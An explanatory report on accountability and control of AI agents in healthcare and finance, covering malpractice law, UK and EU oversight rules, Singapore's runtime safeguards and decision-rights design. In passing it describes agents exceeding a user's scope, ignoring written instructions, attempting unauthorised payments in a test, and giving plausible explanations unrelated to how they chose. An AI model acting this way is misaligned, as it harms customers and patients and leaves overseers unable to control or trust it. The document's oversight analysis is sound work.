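In a National Nurses United survey summarised by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of patient outcomes said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. This matters less if a nurse can ignore the score and treat the patient as she thinks best, but if the score determines how many nurses the ward gets, she has no way to act on her disagreement.

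### Why self-reports can't establish error rates

None of these studies measured how often anyone made a mistake. Nurses may override an AI system whenever it matters, even if they don't feel safe doing so. They may also feel perfectly safe overriding it but miss half of its errors, which they can't report in an interview because they never noticed them.

Hospitals' incident reports may undercount near misses. In the Black Book survey, 33% of nurses said they had become less willing to report one. Suppose a ward still has 60 near misses a month, but its nurses now report 20 of them instead of 30. Reported near misses would fall by a third, and the ward would look safer even though the actual number hadn't changed.

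The NHS trust's log would be a better starting point, because it records overrides whether or not anything went wrong. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of the logged cases and judge whether the AI or the member of staff was right. Researchers could then ask the staff involved whether they had believed they were allowed to overrule the AI. If those who were unsure accepted more wrong recommendations than colleagues with the same software, workload and experience, that would be much better evidence that unclear authority causes errors than anything either group says.

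## Who must answer under current rules

Most rules that apply to AI in hospitals and banks determine who is accountable after something goes wrong, but far fewer determine who may decide beforehand or stop an AI agent mid-task. For example, a nurse could read every statute that applies to her and still not know whether she may cancel an order that an agent has filed.

### Licences and malpractice

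In the United States, state boards license people to practise medicine, nursing and pharmacy, and can suspend a licence even if no patient sues. Boards deal with AI mainly through the licensed people who use it. This is partly why Utah needed a special agreement before an AI agent could renew prescriptions. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards recommended that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its advice.

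Licensing rules sometimes cover who may stop a treatment. In Texas, a nurse who has reason to believe an order is wrong must check it with an appropriate licensed practitioner. If she decides not to give the treatment, she must tell the practitioner who ordered it. The rule implies that she may refuse, but it relies on a practitioner having chosen the treatment. If an agent files a dose under an oncologist's name overnight, the nurse can phone the oncologist, but the oncologist will not have seen the dose.

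To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused an injury. Courts rely on expert witnesses to explain what competent doctors do. That is difficult with AI agents, because few doctors have worked with one long enough to develop a customary practice. The test also takes little account of who had real authority. A court would hold an oncologist who signed thirty doses drafted by an AI agent in a few minutes to the same standard as one who worked out each dose herself.

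### Hospitals and manufacturers

A US hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of its employees. Many hospital doctors are not employees, but some states also let patients sue a hospital for its own failings. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients, including a duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies to ensure good care. A patient could argue that a hospital breached this duty if it installed a dosing agent without deciding who could put the agent's orders on hold. The patient would still have to prove that the unclear authority caused the injury.

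The manufacturer may be liable if the product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to act on the warning or pass it on. This defence looks weaker for an agent that acts before any doctor reads its output. A European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product.

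Suppose the agent's dose poisons a patient with failing kidneys. The patient can sue the oncologist for approving it, the hospital for having no policy and the manufacturer for the design. A court can find all three liable and divide the damages, so none of them escapes liability just because others were involved. But the judgment comes years later, and the pharmacist on duty today can't use it to learn whether she may change a dose. A contract can also move the cost without moving control, for example if the hospital has to agree to cover the manufacturer's losses.

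### California's rule on medical necessity

California is unusual in having an AI law that specifies who may decide. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health insurers. It allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to determine whether care is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

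Before SB 1120, California already barred anyone except a competent clinician from denying care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 explicitly applies this principle to software, but it is less clear about approvals. It bars software from denying, delaying or changing care, which suggests that a program could approve a scan by itself. But it also reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians, and an approval seems to be such a determination.

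Requiring a clinician to decide doesn't guarantee that she has real authority. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a program to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor could hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so SB 1120 would presumably forbid such a review. But a doctor who spent longer on each file while working under a target like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth could comply with the law even if the software still determined most decisions.

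The patients suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict could not have relied on SB 1120, even in California, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules already require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a denial made on medical grounds. UnitedHealth and the patients are still arguing over who decided to deny coverage.

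### A named person, a defined area and reasonable steps

British financial regulation assigns accountability to individual managers before anything goes wrong. Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A sanction under its duty of responsibility depends on four steps.

1. **A named person.** The firm appoints someone to a senior role, such as chief executive or head of risk, and a regulator has to approve the appointment.
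2. **A defined area.** A written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. Larger firms also keep a map of all these responsibilities, so that gaps are easier to see.
3. **A breach in that area.** The firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a part of the business that the person manages.
4. **Reasonable steps.** The regulator has to show that the manager did not do what someone in that position could reasonably be expected to do to prevent or stop the breach. If it succeeds, it can fine the manager or restrict what work he or she may do.

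The fourth step protects a manager from having to answer for every mistake. Suppose a bank's head of lending uses an agent to offer repayment plans to customers who have fallen behind. On Friday the vendor changes the model, and by Wednesday the agent has offered 400 people plans they can't afford. Even though customers were harmed, she has a good defence if she had tested the agent, limited the plans it could offer, arranged to hear about updates and had someone check a sample each day, but a much weaker one if she had only a reassuring letter from the vendor.

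TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including by checking the supplier's letter assuring the bank that it was ready. The system was conventional software, but managers who buy an AI agent face a similar question about how far they can rely on the vendor's assurances.

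The second step is harder to apply to AI, because one agent can affect several managers' areas. The lending agent might involve the heads of lending, technology, risk and compliance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks it unlikely that a senior manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to the colleague in charge of IT. Each manager can face a penalty for her own failure even if others also failed, which in principle should stop managers from relying on each other to check the agent. But four managers who all answer for an agent could still disagree about which of them may switch it off.

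The regime's conduct rule on delegation also requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and then oversee that person effectively. An AI agent is not a person, and the wording leaves it unclear whether giving work to an agent counts as delegation. A bank could treat the agent as a tool the manager uses to do the work herself, or it could treat the employee who supervises the agent as the delegate. The second reading works only if that employee knows they are the delegate and can control the agent.

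### The Mills Review and the guide that followed

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how advanced AI would affect retail finance. FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) came out on 6 July and draws on focus groups, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and responses from firms and consumer groups.

The Mills Review kept the Senior Managers Regime and called the overall framework "sound". It found the regime robust where AI supports a human decision, but said that with more autonomous and opaque systems it may be difficult to identify who was responsible and to keep meaningful human control, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes a passage saying that managers stay accountable "even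 where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control".

The review describes five levels of autonomy with the same role names as Feng and colleagues, but according to Slaughter and May, its "consultant" is the AI, which recommends while the human decides. Accountability is likely to be strained mostly at the last two levels, according to the review, where a person approves actions the AI has prepared or only monitors the results. The review recommends that the FCA's own AI systems stop short of the last level, leaving human supervisors responsible for key decisions.

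According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, responding firms mostly wanted no AI-specific rule changes, but the meaning of "reasonable steps" remained an open question. The review itself recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies "once decisions are distributed across systems", in the words of Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had made much the same request six months earlier, in January 2026, when it called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year. It wanted the guidance to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers need about AI systems that could cause harm. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar requests from lawyers that month. In March the FCA promised examples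 of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026).

The guide has now appeared. The FCA published FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October, with 20 short case studies. It covers agents as well as older kinds of AI, and the FCA plans to update it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) sets out what it recommends on governance:

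- Individual senior managers should be accountable for AI in their own areas and own its risks from the design stage.
- They need not be technical experts, but must understand the system well enough to challenge it.
- Compliance, risk and audit staff should have the authority to intervene.
- Firms should not rely too heavily on a human in the loop to catch bad outcomes, and should consider fixing the model or the way they use it.

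The third recommendation is the closest the guide comes to saying who may stop an agent. The guide's findings are also relevant to whether unclear authority causes problems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms installed AI tools before setting up governance, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions. Adding the governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. These are the FCA's observations of real firms, so they are more useful than predictions, but the FCA chose them as illustrations. They don't show how many firms had the problem or whether customers lost money because of it.

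The guide only partly meets the committee's request, because it creates no new requirements and leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A senior manager can learn from it that she should understand her agent and have a way to escalate problems, but not whether checking 5% of the agent's decisions would count as reasonable.

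More precise rules would have drawbacks. If the FCA declared that checking 5% was enough, firms would check 5% of harmless chatbot replies and 5% of loan denials, and the number would be out of date once the agents changed. The government and regulators also want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability strong, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

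In November the FCA set out expectations for agents that act for consumers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have delegated. A customer might approve every payment or let the agent act within fixed limits. The FCA also plans to work with the industry and AI companies to develop a "trusted framework" that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The UK therefore has a settled rule that firms answer for their agents, but no common standard yet for recording what an agent may do.

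### FINRA's warning about scope and authority

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". FINRA doesn't define the phrase, but "actual" and "intended" could describe different failures. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep her cash below 5% of her portfolio, and it puts the excess into a fund that borrows money to triple the market's daily movements. The agent stayed within her actual instruction but did something she never intended. If it also sold her existing shares to buy more of the fund, it would have exceeded her actual instruction too.

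Established rules govern a human broker's authority to trade. An AI agent has no legal duties of its own, and under the American Law Institute's widely cited summary of agency law, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense, so the brokerage has to answer for what it does. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and FINRA applies its rules whatever technology the firm uses.

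Rule 3110 also requires firms to assign each registered person, such as a licensed broker, to a named supervisor. An AI agent is not a registered person, so this part of the rule does not require firms to name a supervisor for it. The firm must still supervise the business in which the agent trades, and a careful firm would name someone anyway. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict them, but leaves those decisions to the firms. Ruppert adds that his observations on agents create no new requirements.

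### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

A small Canadian case shows what can happen when a company tries to deny responsibility for its software. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

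In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

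This was a consumer dispute before a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot gave information and did not issue or refund tickets. Air Canada also barely explained its argument, so a better-prepared company might make a stronger one. The result is still consistent with rules elsewhere. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. In October, the FCA and three other British regulators stated that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

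Moffatt's case was simple because only one company was involved. If a hospital's agent uses a vendor's model to carry out a doctor's instruction, a court can readily reject the idea that the agent should answer for itself, but it would still have to choose among the hospital, the vendor and the doctor.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals more directly with the powers of the person in charge. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or prioritise emergency patients. They also cover AI in many medical devices. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, and the high-risk list doesn't include ordinary trading.

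Article 14 applies to the companies that develop these systems. They have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk. As far as appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
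- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the hospitals and banks that use the systems. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would have difficulty showing that it had complied if its overseer needed a manager's permission to stop the system.

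The Act still leaves much of the division of work to the organisation. It does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and it doesn't say whether the overseer in a hospital should be a nurse, a pharmacist or a doctor. If a hospital gives all three the power to override an agent, they could give conflicting instructions. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since the training in Skitka's study did not help students notice events that the aid had missed.

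These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can test how well they work. Most of them were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

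Older EU data protection law already depends in some cases on who really decides. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't rely on an official's signature if the official nearly always follows the score. This test is much closer to Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority than anything in the Senior Managers Regime, though courts will have to work out how strong the reliance must be.

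### Whether existing duties are enough

Regulators and many firms think existing duties are enough because someone is always answerable. In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), respondents considered firms' governance and the senior managers' rules sufficient for AI risks, and respondents to the Mills Review later said much the same. Firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives. A manager who knows she will have to answer for an agent has reason to limit it, test it and appoint someone to watch it. She also knows her business better than a regulator, so she may be better placed to decide who should be able to stop the agent.

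The opposing argument is that the rules name a person without giving that person workable control. A manager may have bought a model she can't inspect from a vendor that can change it at any time. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts to oversee their most important outside AI systems, according to Legal 500. Some may also have made their own checks, but a manager who relied on the vendor's assurance alone would be in much the same position as Abarca at TSB.

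Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as control. A senior manager can refuse to install an agent, cap the amounts it handles or insist on a contract that gives her notice of changes. If she chose not to do these things, it seems fair to hold her accountable. The "reasonable steps" test also excuses her if she did what she could. For senior managers, the existing duties look basically sound, and the main weakness is that nobody can tell them in advance how much checking is enough.

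The criticism is much stronger in the case of clinicians and junior staff. An oncologist usually doesn't choose the hospital's agent, set its limits or decide how many drafts she has to sign in an afternoon. Her workload can be considered in a malpractice case, but it doesn't reliably excuse her. No general rule requires her hospital to tell her and the pharmacist whose decision takes priority. In Europe, Article 26 would help by requiring that overseers have competence, authority and support. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents recommends that organisations decide beforehand which actions need human approval.

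The disagreement may matter less for now because most financial firms still describe their agents as assistants. In the October survey, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The October survey updates the 2024 one, but their 2% figures measure different things, and both rely on firms' descriptions of their own systems.

Enforcement decisions would show what "reasonable steps" means for an AI agent, but a regulator can bring a case only after a firm has broken a rule. The FCA plans to extend its incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses. If firms also had to report who noticed the problem, who was allowed to stop the agent and how long it took, the FCA could see whether the people it holds accountable had any control before customers lost money.

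## Organisational safeguards and the evidence for them

A hospital or bank doesn't need to wait for a regulator before deciding who may stop an AI agent. Most methods for doing this predate AI agents and come from accounting, aviation, factories and airport security. Hardly anyone has tested them on agents, so the case for them rests mostly on experience in those fields or on argument alone.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Best support |
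|---|---|---|---|
| Table of decision rights | Nobody has a task, or two people have it | Time to write, teach and update it | Argument |
| Named owner who can suspend the agent | Nobody has the task of stopping it | Cover for nights and weekends | Companies' own accounts |
| Separate proposer and approver | The agent in effect approves its own work | A second person's time, and delay | Long use in accounting |
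| Software check before each action | Authority shifts without notice | Turning rules into code; blocking good actions | A test on invented cases |
| Checkpoints and escalation | Difficult cases reach nobody | Reviewers' time | Argument |
| Judgment before seeing the AI's answer | One person signs but the agent decides | Doing the work twice | Trials, with mixed results |
| Planted test errors | Same | Extra cases; a planted error might get through | Airport screening |
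| Tracking override rates | Same | Staff may feel watched | Argument |
| Protected right to stop | Staff don't dare to use a right they have | Needless stops | One hospital trial of a similar right, which found no clear benefit |
| Incident review | Any of the four forms | Investigators' time | Aviation |

### Deciding who decides

A decision-rights table names who may take each step of a task. Organisations often write one that covers only the normal case, although people mostly need it when somebody disagrees, is away or wants to stop everything. The table below covers those situations for two hypothetical tasks, a clinic's prescription renewals and a company's payments to suppliers.

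| | Prescription renewal | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone | Check the record and draft a renewal at the same dose for up to 90 days | Match the invoice to the order and delivery; pay up to $5,000 to a known supplier whose bank details have not changed |
| Normal case | The duty physician approves or refuses each draft | The accounts manager approves or refuses anything else |
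| Disagreement | A pharmacist's objection puts the renewal on hold. If she and the physician can't agree within two hours, the medical director on call decides | If the buyer and the accounts manager disagree about a delivery, the payment waits. The finance director decides by the end of the next working day |
| Absent approver | After two hours, the draft goes to the covering physician. If the patient would run out first, the pharmacist may supply a few days' tablets where the law allows | After one working day, the payment goes to the deputy manager, or to the finance director if the deputy ordered the goods. Silence never counts as approval |
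| Emergency stop | Any nurse, pharmacist or physician may suspend the agent without asking. Staff take over its drafts | Anyone in the finance team may suspend the agent without asking. The manager on duty asks the bank to recall recent payments |
| Restart | The medical director | The finance director |
| Who must explain an error | The physician for a renewal she approved; the medical director for the agent's limits | The manager for a payment she approved; the finance director for the agent's limits |

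Under the rule in the disagreement row, a hold overrides an approval until a third person decides, which would have settled the earlier conflict between the oncologist and the pharmacist over one dose. The two tasks need different rules for an absent approver because a supplier can wait until Monday to be paid, but a patient who misses epilepsy tablets over a weekend could have a seizure.

A table showing who has authority over each decision is easy to write, but staff have to know what is in it. Citigroup's traders repeatedly broke a written approval rule because they did not know about it. A manager could check staff's knowledge by asking six people on a night shift to fill in blank copies of the table, then comparing their answers. Authority is unclear wherever the answers differ. No trial appears to have tested whether such tables reduce errors.

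Someone also has to be accountable for the agent as a whole. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, describes One New Zealand, a telecoms company with more than fifty AI agents. The company requires each agent to have a named business owner, accountable for its results, before it is deployed. For an agent that reconciles accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance specialist on the AI team looked after it day to day. The briefing draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. The briefing shows that a large firm can work this way, but it does not show that naming an owner prevents mistakes.

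An agent's owner is little help if nobody can reach them when the agent fails. The same problem can arise under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes banks name an accountable person. An agent may run for all 168 hours of the week, and covering them would take at least five people working 40 hours each. Few organisations will hire five owners, so the owner has to give whoever is on shift the power to suspend the agent.

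The agent's owner may also not want to stop it. A finance chief who has promised the board savings from the agent has a reason to let a doubtful run finish. Somebody who gains nothing from the agent's output, such as a risk officer, should therefore also have the power to stop it.

### Separating the proposer from the approver

Accountants have long required one employee to request a payment and another to approve it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a mistake goes through only if both people miss it. An AI agent can weaken this safeguard even if a human still signs. If the agent matches the invoice to the order, argues for paying it and reports that the delivery arrived, the approver depends on the agent for everything she is supposed to check. Making a second agent the approver may not help much if both run on the same model, since they are likely to misread the same invoice.

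Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose keeping language models out of the approval step wherever programmers can write the rules as code. The agent fills in a structured proposal with details such as the amount and the recipient. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the agent's mandate and, if it complies, issues a permission that works once and only for that exact payment, so the payment fails if the agent later changes the recipient.

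The test used 48 invented cases in treasury operations, trade finance, lending and investment. Of these, 36 involved an attempt at an unauthorised action, such as a payment above the limit, under an expired mandate or without a required approval. All 36 attempts succeeded with no independent control, 20 succeeded with ordinary checks in the same software layer as the agent, and none succeeded with the separate program. All three versions allowed the eight legitimate cases.

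The test did not use a live language model, and the researchers point out that a mandatory check should be expected to score perfectly. The result shows that the control works as intended. It can't show how often a bank's agents would attempt such payments, and eight legitimate cases are far too few to estimate how many legitimate payments a bank's real rules would block.

The evidence for a second human check is less encouraging. Hospitals often have two nurses check a high-risk drug, but a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues in *BMJ Quality & Safety* found too little evidence to say that two checks prevent more errors than one. A second check may add little because each checker relies on the other, as in the earlier worked example.

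### Checking each action in software

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology firms. "Runtime" is the moment when the agent acts. SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components of SAFR. For example, a bank could apply them when an agent proposes to pay a $9,000 invoice from one of the bank's own suppliers.

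1. **Agent identity.** The software confirms that the proposal comes from an agent on the bank's register. It does this before it evaluates anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** It looks up the rules for this action, which can come from regulation, company policy, product terms or limits that a user has set. Here it finds that the agent may pay only $5,000 alone.
3. **Disposition engine.** It chooses one of four outcomes, which are to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring. Here it escalates the payment to the accounts manager.
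4. **Audit log.** It records the proposal, the rules it applied and the outcome, in a form that reveals any later tampering.

A structured record accompanies the proposal through these steps. It contains what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.

SAFR's main strength is that the checkpoint is outside the agent. In the earlier chemotherapy example, such a checkpoint would still have required the oncologist's signature after the vendor's update, because the update changed the agent but not the hospital's rulebook. Someone could also change the rulebook, so changes to it need an approver too.

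The bank still has to decide who receives an escalated case, because SAFR can enforce a decision-rights table but can't create one. The software can send the payment to the accounts manager only if someone has recorded that she is the approver and who replaces her when she is away. Bryan Keasberry of the compliance software company Fenergo says in The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?* that risk, compliance, operations and business staff all have to agree on how much human review each decision needs. He considers getting that agreement harder than building the technology.

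Institutions can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build the agent to produce a record before each proposed action, or put a gateway between an existing agent and the bank's systems to intercept the agent's requests. The first way works only if the agent records everything it does. A gateway doesn't depend on the agent to do this, but it can't stop actions that bypass it.

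The agent's stated reason for a payment may also be unreliable, because a language model can give a convincing reason that has little to do with how it chose the payment. Gong and colleagues address this by logging the agent's explanation separately from the reason for the authorisation, which comes from the fixed rules. An investigator can then distinguish the rule's reason, such as "the amount was under the limit", from the agent's explanation, such as "the supplier was urgent".

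SAFR is not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it does not set supervisory expectations or indicate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* predicts that MAS inspectors will ask about it anyway, because earlier MAS frameworks for AI also began as voluntary work with industry. A bank choosing between two designs might reasonably give this prediction some weight.

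Companies that contributed examples include Mastercard, Visa, Manulife and the Singaporean bank OCBC. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026), firms have applied SAFR to routine payments, document reviews for wealth managers and drafting materials for clients. These examples help show that the framework fits real work, but none is a controlled comparison of losses with and without it.

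Registration is harder when the agent belongs to a customer. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money* reports that banks have little information about these outside agents' identities or mandates. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted them, and some banks are rewriting their user agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do. MAS plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol. Until something like it exists, a bank may not know whether a customer authorised an order from their agent, and a clause in the user agreement only determines who pays for any losses.

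### Singapore's framework for other organisations

SAFR is for financial firms, but a hospital could use advice from another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reached version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep humans accountable, install technical controls and prepare the people who use the agent.

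Several of its recommendations concern authority directly. A person should not be able to give an agent more permissions than she has, which would stop a junior doctor's agent from signing what only a consultant may sign. Organisations should prefer access controls to written instructions, since an agent may ignore an instruction not to open a database but can't open one that its account has no access to. They should also define which changes to a system trigger a review. In the company's description of PwC Singapore's report-writing agents, for example, the team that built the agents, rather than their users, monitors changes in the underlying model.

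IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when no human supervisor can be reached. That is a good rule for payments, but in medicine refusing to act can harm the patient as much as acting wrongly. A hospital therefore needs a safe fallback for each task, such as the few days' supply of tablets in the table above.

The framework is less definite about who is in charge of an agent. It recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. But naming a department doesn't establish which person to call at night, and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. Gong and colleagues require a named person. IMDA also illustrates how to divide work among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. Leaders set the escalation process and users report problems, but IMDA doesn't list the right to switch the agent off among any group's responsibilities.

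IMDA's evidence consists of practices that companies and government agencies consider good, and the companies' case studies. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses qualify and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow.

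This is about as clear as a mandate can be, but a limit on the total would not catch an agent that overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount. So although the credential keeps the agent within its authority, somebody still has to check that the agent used that authority correctly.

### When the agent should ask a person

Safin and Balta recommend fixed checkpoints for steps that the organisation knows in advance need oversight, and escalation by the agent where its reliability varies from case to case in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. They also warn that an agent that escalates too often, or too vaguely, loses its users' trust.

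Checkpoints are easy to audit because an inspector can check whether a required approval exists. However, they cause delays because they also stop all the cases in which nothing is wrong. Escalation causes fewer delays but depends on the agent recognising its own mistakes, so an agent that confidently misreads a blood test will not ask for help with it.

A third way is to have separate software alert a person when an agent's action looks unusual. IMDA's examples include an agent that opens a database outside its normal work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. A hospital could flag any dose that differs by more than a fifth from the patient's last one. This catches some errors that the agent doesn't notice, but it misses dangerous doses that look ordinary, such as last month's dose for a patient whose kidneys have since failed.

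It seems most sensible to require a human check for the few steps that are always serious, and to refer other cases to a person when the action is unusual or the agent is unsure. Safin and Balta's argument is conceptual, and no trial has compared these arrangements. Utah's pilot at least shows that physicians can measure how often an agent escalates appropriately.

### How many agents one person can supervise

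Suppose an agent handles 120 cases an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking every case requires six people working without breaks. One person can check 20 cases an hour, or one in six. If her manager asks her to approve all 120, she has 30 seconds for each.

Escalation reduces the work, but the escalated cases alone would still need nearly two people. If the agent escalated 28% of its cases, as Utah's did, people would have to handle about 34 cases an hour. At three minutes each, these would take 101 minutes.

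The same arithmetic gives a limit on the number of agents per supervisor:

number of agents = minutes she has per hour ÷ (cases per agent per hour × share escalated × minutes per check).

If an agent handles 12 cases an hour and escalates one in ten, and each escalation takes a supervisor three minutes, the agent takes up 3.6 minutes of the supervisor's time per hour. A supervisor who can spend half of every hour on escalations can supervise eight such agents.

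She needs the other half because cases don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly three minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 1.4 minutes with eight agents. If a vendor's update then makes the agents escalate one case in five, her checks still fit within the hour, at almost 58 minutes, but the average wait rises to 36 minutes. A supervisor under that pressure will probably check faster, so her approvals will mean less even though her authority hasn't changed.

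Human review is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70–75% of the cost of running one bank's AI customer service agent. Tokens (the units of text that AI providers charge for) made up only 20–25%. The estimate covers a single agent, and Pan's employer sells software to banks, but managers are tempted to reduce checks when they make up so much of the cost.

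### Why more approvals can mean less checking

Adding approvals can therefore make matters worse. A person who has to approve every action soon approves most of them by habit, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-up. The organisation then has real oversight of hardly any of the actions it has signatures for, and it is less clear who decided on them than if the agent had acted alone.

The usual reply is that checks should concentrate on decisions that are risky or hard to reverse. Suppose 20 of the 120 cases each hour are large payments, where an error costs $5,000, and the other 100 are small ones, where it costs $50. If the agent gets 2% of both kinds wrong, errors cost an average of $2,100 an hour, of which $2,000 comes from the large payments. For the same cost in her time, a reviewer who catches every error in the cases she checks would save an average of $350 an hour by checking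 20 cases at random, and $2,000 by checking the 20 large ones.

Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, applies this principle to its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

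The case study also shows how easily a firm can misjudge reversibility. It treats errors in the first group as correctable without lasting damage. Yet if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but the impostor will still know what he read in the meantime. Similarly, cancelling a prescription doesn't take back medicine the patient has already collected. The organisation has to ask whether it can undo an error's consequences as well as the entry in the system.

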